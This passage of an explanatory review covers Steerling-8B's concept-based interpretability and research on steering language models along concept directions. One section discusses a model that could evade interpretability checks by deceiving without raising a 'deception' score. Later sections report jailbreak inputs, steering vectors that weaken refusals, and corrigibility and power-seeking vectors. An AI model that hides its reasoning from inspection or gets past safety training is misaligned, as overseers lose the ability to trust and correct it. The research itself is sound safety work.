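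For the same reason, an exact sum is not evidence that the concepts mean anything. If someone picked 33,000 random directions in an ordinary language model, gave them random scores and called the rest a residual, the model's logits would split just as exactly. Steerling-8B differs because training gave its concepts labels and kept the residual fairly small.

The formula also explains only the last step. The concept module contains about 4% of the model's parameters. Most of the rest are in an ordinary network that turns the text into *h*, and the formula doesn't explain why that network produced those numbers or why "veterinary care" scored 0.8. Madsen and colleagues write that they do not claim people can understand the entire model.

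The Steerling-8B paper claims that the model is *inherently interpretable*, which it defines by five conditions. Three concern causal faithfulness: a concept must take part in computing the output, its stated contribution must predict the effect of editing it, and the edited state must resemble states the model encountered in training. The other two concern semantic faithfulness: a concept's name must describe what its score contains, and the concepts together must account for enough of the prediction. Leakage violates the naming condition. In the paper's example, a "sports" score that also contains information about gender still correctly predicts the effect of an edit, but its name is incomplete.

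The first two conditions hold by construction at the last step. The evidence that the concepts' names are accurate is weaker. For a random sample of concepts, Mistral rated how well each name matched the tokens that the concept's direction favours most, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. This tests how an active concept affects the output, but not what activates it, so a "sports" concept that also responded to gender could still be rated highly.

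### The objection to training on interpretability signals

In a forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic calls the concept loss an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which refers to training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training rewards signals that look right even if something else drives the model's behaviour, so people may become unable to notice a problem. The critic worries that Steerling-8B could appear interpretable while the concepts credited with an output have no causal effect on its decisions.

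The company sees training on concepts as the solution. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can find a concept in an ordinary model even if the model never uses it, because ordinary training does not require a model to compute with variables people can understand. They argue that an explanation is trustworthy only if training made it part of the computation.

The danger is smaller here than if developers trained a model to avoid triggering a deception detector. Steerling-8B's labels describe the content of existing text, and no part of its loss rewards it for looking honest. But the critic is right that the network can achieve a low concept loss by scoring topics accurately and still choose its tokens mainly through the discovered concepts and the residual. The risk would grow if developers began to penalise the model whenever its score for a concept such as "deception" rose, because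 it could then lower its loss by deceiving people without raising that score.

### What the concepts cost in capability

To test whether concepts make a model worse, the company trained small left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of compute. For each variant, it fitted a power law to the lowest loss at each compute budget. The exponent was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them for left-to-right models, and −0.053 and −0.072 for diffusion models. The company concludes that interpretability carries a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale.

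However, a different exponent means that the gap between two models changes as they grow. Here it changes in favour of the models with concepts, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to a distortion in the results for small models. In a model with 10 million parameters, the concept module accounts for about 89% of the parameters. Such models perform unusually badly for their size, which makes the later improvement look steep. The experiments therefore show no sign that concepts reduce performance more as models grow, but they don't establish how much concepts reduce it at 8 billion parameters. Measuring that would require a copy of Steerling-8B trained on the same data without concepts, but the company compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models.

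In the table, compute is relative to Steerling-8B and scores are average percentages. The two score columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Compute | Base model | Tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 5 | 60.4 | – |
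| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Steerling-8B's base score is about 11% below the average of the others, close to the company's summary of "within ~10%". After instruction tuning, it is 26% below. LLaDA, the most similar model, is also a diffusion model. It used about twice the compute and did far better on both sets of tests. All of these are small models from 2023 to 2025.

Much of the gap may come from training choices unrelated to concepts. The company found that it had hidden too many tokens late in the main training and included too little mathematics and code. Correcting both in the second stage raised the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 29.8% to 46.4%.

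The company also reports that interpretability improves with scale, because all four of its measures improved with compute in the small models. However, the measures did not improve steadily during Steerling-8B's training. The score for the match between concept names and favoured tokens peaked near 4 in the first third of the main training, then fell to 3.73. In the last third, the known and discovered concepts began to overlap much more.

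### Steering compared with prompting

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, the company adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at every hidden token, in a series of layers before the concept module. Researchers steer ordinary models in much the same way, but they have to estimate the direction, while Steerling-8B learned it in training. The exact formula doesn't predict the result of this kind of steering, because the added direction passes through layers of the opaque network before it reaches the concept module.

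The main test used 72 randomly chosen concepts. Steerling-8B continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept was present and from 0 to 2 on fluency and coherence. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low. For comparison, the researchers put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

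| Training stage and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main training, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text, so prompting had the better combined score. After the second stage, steering almost matched the score that prompting had reached with the weaker earlier model. A fair comparison would prompt the later model, which should write better than the earlier one. The combined score can also overstate quality, because it can be high even if some texts are fluent but off topic and others are on topic but garbled. When the researchers computed it for each text and then averaged, the second-stage model scored 0.96.

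After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the directions that express them. This can happen because the model uses one set of weights to detect a concept and another to express it, so adding the direction that expresses "veterinary care" does not necessarily raise the model's detection score for that concept.

The second stage therefore included four short phases of training for steering, on text with labels for individual tokens. The program added a concept's direction, then rewarded the model for a high score on that concept and for choosing tokens typical of it. The company compared two shorter runs that differed only in these phases. The combined score was 1.09 without them and 1.19 with them, mostly because the text was better, and benchmark results barely changed. However, a high score after steering is no longer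 independent evidence that the model detects the concept, because training rewarded that response.

Safety would often require removing a concept instead. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* gives examples of this. Subtracting a concept's effect from the logits also raises every token that the concept had lowered. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" in this way promoted words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The company's method therefore lowers only the tokens that a concept favours.

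Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), published when the company released the model, makes a bolder claim, describing concept steering as "replacing thousands of safety training examples". The test with 72 concepts does not support this, because it measured how well steering adds a random topic. It did not count harmful answers before and after steering, or compare a steered model with one that had ordinary safety training.

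### What outsiders have tested

Guide Labs published software for running the model but not for training it, so outsiders cannot use this software to repeat the training or the scaling comparison. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, an engineer named Morishige describes running the model on a local machine. This confirms that the released model works, but it doesn't reproduce the company's benchmark or steering scores.

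In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could correct Steerling-8B's mistakes. They gave the model 400 short descriptions of patients and messages from them, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. It flagged 51 of the hazards, or 35%.

The researchers then tried to improve on this in the 200 physician-written cases, where the model had caught 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, they directly set the scores of the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard, instead of adding directions in earlier layers. The best of five settings corrected 17 missed hazards but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. Oddly, this setting was zero, which switches the hazard concepts off. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference from the hazard concepts was not statistically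 significant.

Basu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the concepts contributing very little, which they infer from 99.92% of the concept scores being below 0.01. However, the remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is about 27, close to the 32 that the design allows for each token. The company intended the scores to be sparse, and their sparsity does not show that the active concepts are unimportant.

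The model's unstable answers may be a better explanation. If it flagged a random 36% of the cases on each run, it would "correct" about 36% of its misses and "lose" about 64% of its detections without any steering. The results with random concepts, 31% and 62%, are close to that. The paper specifies a method that always produces the same answer for two of the other techniques it tested, but not for Steerling-8B. Before steering, the model had also flagged 30% of the harmless cases, so it could hardly tell hazards from harmless messages.

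The study is therefore good evidence that editing concept scores did not make this model useful for medical triage, but weak evidence about concept steering on tasks the model can do. A better test would use the instruction-tuned version, ensure that it gives the same answers on every run, and include the company's own steering method.

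## Steering language models along concept directions

Unlike Steerling-8B, most language models have no built-in list of concept directions. Researchers who can read and edit a model's activations can still look for a concept's direction after training and shift the activations along it. A person names the concept, but the direction comes from what the model has already learned.

### Two sources of directions

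The simplest method takes a difference of means.

1. Collect texts that express the concept and similar texts that don't, and run the model on both sets.
2. At one layer, average the activations over each set and subtract: *v* = μ_with − μ_without.
3. While the model writes, add α*v* to the activations at that layer for every token.

Suppose the activations held only two numbers. If polite texts average (5, 2) and other texts average (1, 2), the difference *v* is (4, 0), and adding α*v* with α = 0.5 changes (1, 3) to (3, 3). If the polite texts were also more formal, their average might be (5, 4). Then *v* would be (4, 2), and adding it would make the model's output more formal as well as more polite. The two sets of texts should therefore differ as little as possible except in the concept.

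A sparse autoencoder, which De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts in image classifiers, provides many directions at once, without anyone choosing the concepts first. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write its feature scores *f* and the rebuilt activations *ĥ* as

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *h* stands for the original activations, and σ sets every score below a threshold to zero. Each feature *j* has its own direction *d*ⱼ, a column of *W*_dec. A language model usually names the features afterwards.

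To steer with feature *j*, researchers set its score to a chosen value *a*, rebuild the activations, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

$$h' = h + (a - f_j)\,d_j$$

If the feature's score was 40 and the researchers set it to 300, the edit adds 260 times the feature's direction. The edit is therefore a steering vector that is smaller when the feature is already active.

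### Why one push moves several concepts

A model represents far more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A push of strength *s* along one direction moves the activations along another by

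$$s\cos\theta$$

If the cosine between two concept directions is 0.3, a push of strength 8 along one also moves the representation by 2.4 along the other. Halving the push halves both this side effect and the intended effect.

Steering along one direction has little effect along unrelated ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the same push would shift the activation along the second direction by about 0.13. A cosine of 0.3 therefore suggests either that the model links the two concepts or that they occurred together in the texts used to find the vector. This arithmetic applies only to the layer that receives the push. Later layers can amplify or cancel the shift, so researchers have to measure side effects in the model's output.

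### AxBench

Early demonstrations of steering mostly showed striking examples. AxBench, a benchmark released in January 2025, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, taken from the names of autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. The model answers general instructions while each method tries to bring the concept into its answers. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

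$$\frac{3}{1/\text{concept}+1/\text{instruction}+1/\text{fluency}}$$

A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer rated zero for fluency, relevance or expression of the concept scores zero overall, so a method gains nothing by repeating the concept in garbled text.

The table gives results for steering at layer 20, as reprinted in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026). For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model with less compute by training a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 trains a single direction to produce texts with the concept.

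| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting worked best on both models, and the autoencoder features worked worst, even though the concepts tested were the features' own names. One likely reason is that a feature's name describes the texts that activate it, which may differ from what the feature makes the model write. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. But for someone who only wants the behaviour, that training is a good reason to use a prompt.

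### Better features and better-placed pushes

Later work shows that AxBench underestimated autoencoders. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), most features are good at either detecting a concept or producing it, but not both. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoder's score on the larger Gemma model.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen used human labels to name features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of their effect on the output. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features. On several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result but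 below prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is not like for like, because the tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, so LoRA might have too if the researchers had retrained it. Because they selected the best matches, the result shows only that autoencoders contain many features that steer well. Someone who starts with a particular concept may find no good feature for it. The features nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, which suggests that their remaining disadvantage is mostly in fluency and relevance.

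Heyman and Vandeputte offer an explanation for that damage. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changes the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore let the activations *h* at each token determine the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h+b)\,v$$

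If *w*·*h* + *b* is 1.5 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the method adds 1.5α*v* at the first and nothing at the second. Training adjusts *w*, *b* and *v* to imitate the changes a successful prompt makes. The best version, which acts at every layer, scored 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one, higher than prompting on both. But on the smaller model, its answers were noticeably less relevant than prompted ones.

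The token from which researchers extract the vector also matters. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and kinds of expertise, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To activate a concept, they added a sentence before an ordinary prompt, such as a request to play someone afraid of marriage. They then read the activations at one of the formatting markers that precede the model's reply.

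An earlier method always read the same marker and successfully steered 49.3% of the concepts. Steering with that marker worked for only 10% of fears, compared with 75% for a different marker. For moods, the first marker did better, with 99% against 73%. Davarmanesh and colleagues chose, at each layer, the marker with the most attention weight on the added sentence. This change alone raised the success rate to 78.2%.

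They also weighted each example prompt by the model's attention to the added sentence, since that sentence matters more for some prompts than others. A fear of snakes affects the answer to a question about one's greatest fear, but probably not to a question about the colour of the sky. This weighting brought the success rate above 90%, and the full method reached about 95%. They also used attention to identify which layers to steer. Steering layers that attended heavily to the added sentence worked much better than steering those that did not, though on the 8-billion-parameter model steering every layer worked best. Because success depends so much on the method, a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

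### Social bias and other concepts that matter for alignment

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first careful test of how steering affects a commercial model's social biases. Anthropic varied 29 autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one at a time. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but its accuracy fell sharply beyond that range.

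Some features had effects that did not match their names. Raising a feature for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration by about 22%, while a feature for immigration itself shifted them by only 4%. Overlapping directions or interactions in later layers could cause this. Two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested, with little loss of capability. In a small comparison, prompting had about as many side effects as steering with features.

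A name such as "gender bias awareness" also leaves open whether more of the feature means more bias or less. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining each direction with a pair of opposites, such as pursuing a goal honestly and exploiting the reward system. A language model takes a short description of the contrast, invents a situation, and writes two stories about it, one for each side. The vector is the difference of means over 1,000 such pairs. The researchers made 1,036 vectors this way for concepts relevant to safety, for about $500, or 48 cents each.

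Their results also show that accurate detection does not guarantee a reliable direction. With only eight stories per side, a vector ranked a story from one side above a story from the other 81–93% of the time. But two vectors made from different sets of eight stories pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47, so steering with them could have different side effects. The cosine similarity rose above 0.9 with 128 stories per side and reached 0.99 with 500.

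Scherbakov and colleagues then chose the layer and strength that steered best for each of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Average scores were between 1.18 and 1.27 on a scale like AxBench's. The scores are not comparable with AxBench's because the prompts already concerned the theme of each pair, which makes the concept easier to express. Using the vectors, the researchers also found at least one clear example of every pair in real conversations or web pages. They acknowledge that a high reading can still come from a related concept.

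They also tried the vectors as a defence. Certain inputs designed to get past a model's safety training shifted its activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content. Pushing the activations back lowered the average harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.53 to 0.08. A random push of the same size lowered it to 0.38, so about a third of the improvement may have come from disrupting the input rather than from the concepts. On a Llama model, pushing the activations back lowered the score from 0.34 to 0.20, while a random push hardly changed it. Neither model refused harmless requests more often.

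### The safety cost, and how to reduce it

Steering can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Models have a direction associated with refusing requests, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a steering vector's cosine similarity with this direction predicts its effect on safety across six models. Vectors that point away from refusal make harmful answers more likely. If the cosine similarity is −0.3, steering at strength 8 shifts the model's activations by −2.4 along the refusal direction.

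An obvious repair is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. For a direction *r* of length 1, the repaired vector is

$$v^{*}=v-(r\cdot v)\,r$$

If a steering vector has length 8 and a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction, projecting out that direction removes the entire shift of 2.4 along it and reduces the push along the vector's original direction only from 8 to about 7.3. In practice, the projection helps less than these numbers suggest, because refusal depends on more than one direction.

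Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore train *r* instead of using the known refusal direction. They search for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests. Removing it must keep the steered text close to what the original vector produced and must not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests, most of which were worded to get past the model's safety training.

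| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

On the Llama model, the corrigibility vector made answers more corrigible but raised the success rate of harmful requests by 18 percentage points. The repaired vector raised it by less than 2 points and made the model just as corrigible. Across all three behaviours, the repaired vectors had between 88% and 113% of the original effect, depending on the model.

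Both limits on the search were necessary. Without them, the repaired corrigibility vector raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless requests by 50 percentage points. With them, refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vector. The repair covers only the side effect that Li and Kasneci trained it to remove, so it does not protect against changes that nobody thought to measure, such as the rise in age bias that Anthropic found.

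### When steering beats an instruction

The broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), favours prompting. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on language quality, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and refusals. No steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. The average weights eleven measures equally, so a user who cares about only a few of them might rank the methods differently.

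The table gives some of the results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2. All changes are relative to the same model without steering.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

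Side effects often grew when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. For difference of means, the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled, and only 46% of the overall benefit remained, while prompting kept all of its benefit. A vector that seems safe in English therefore needs separate tests in other languages.

Steering works better than prompting when a user needs a concept expressed more strongly than an instruction achieves and can accept less relevant answers. The user can also adjust steering strength in small steps, which is hard to do by rewording a prompt.

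Steering can also strengthen an instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether models followed formatting rules. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them with an instruction alone, 71.9% with the best steering method alone and up to 93.1% with both, and its answers stayed about as coherent. For a Mistral model, the combination raised compliance from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Steering alone works poorly for rules such as "use three sections", because a single vector for "sections" does not specify how many.

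A third use of steering is when other text in a prompt may override an instruction, since a steering vector acts directly on the activations. Scherbakov and colleagues' defence is an example. However, they chose its directions after seeing how the attacks changed the activations, and new attacks may change them differently.

Researchers also use steering to check what a direction means. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage, which makes it less suitable for products, but they value it as an experiment. If steering along a feature labelled "baseball" makes a model write about baseball, the label describes an effect of the feature, not just a pattern in the texts used to name it. Telling the model to write about baseball would not test the label.
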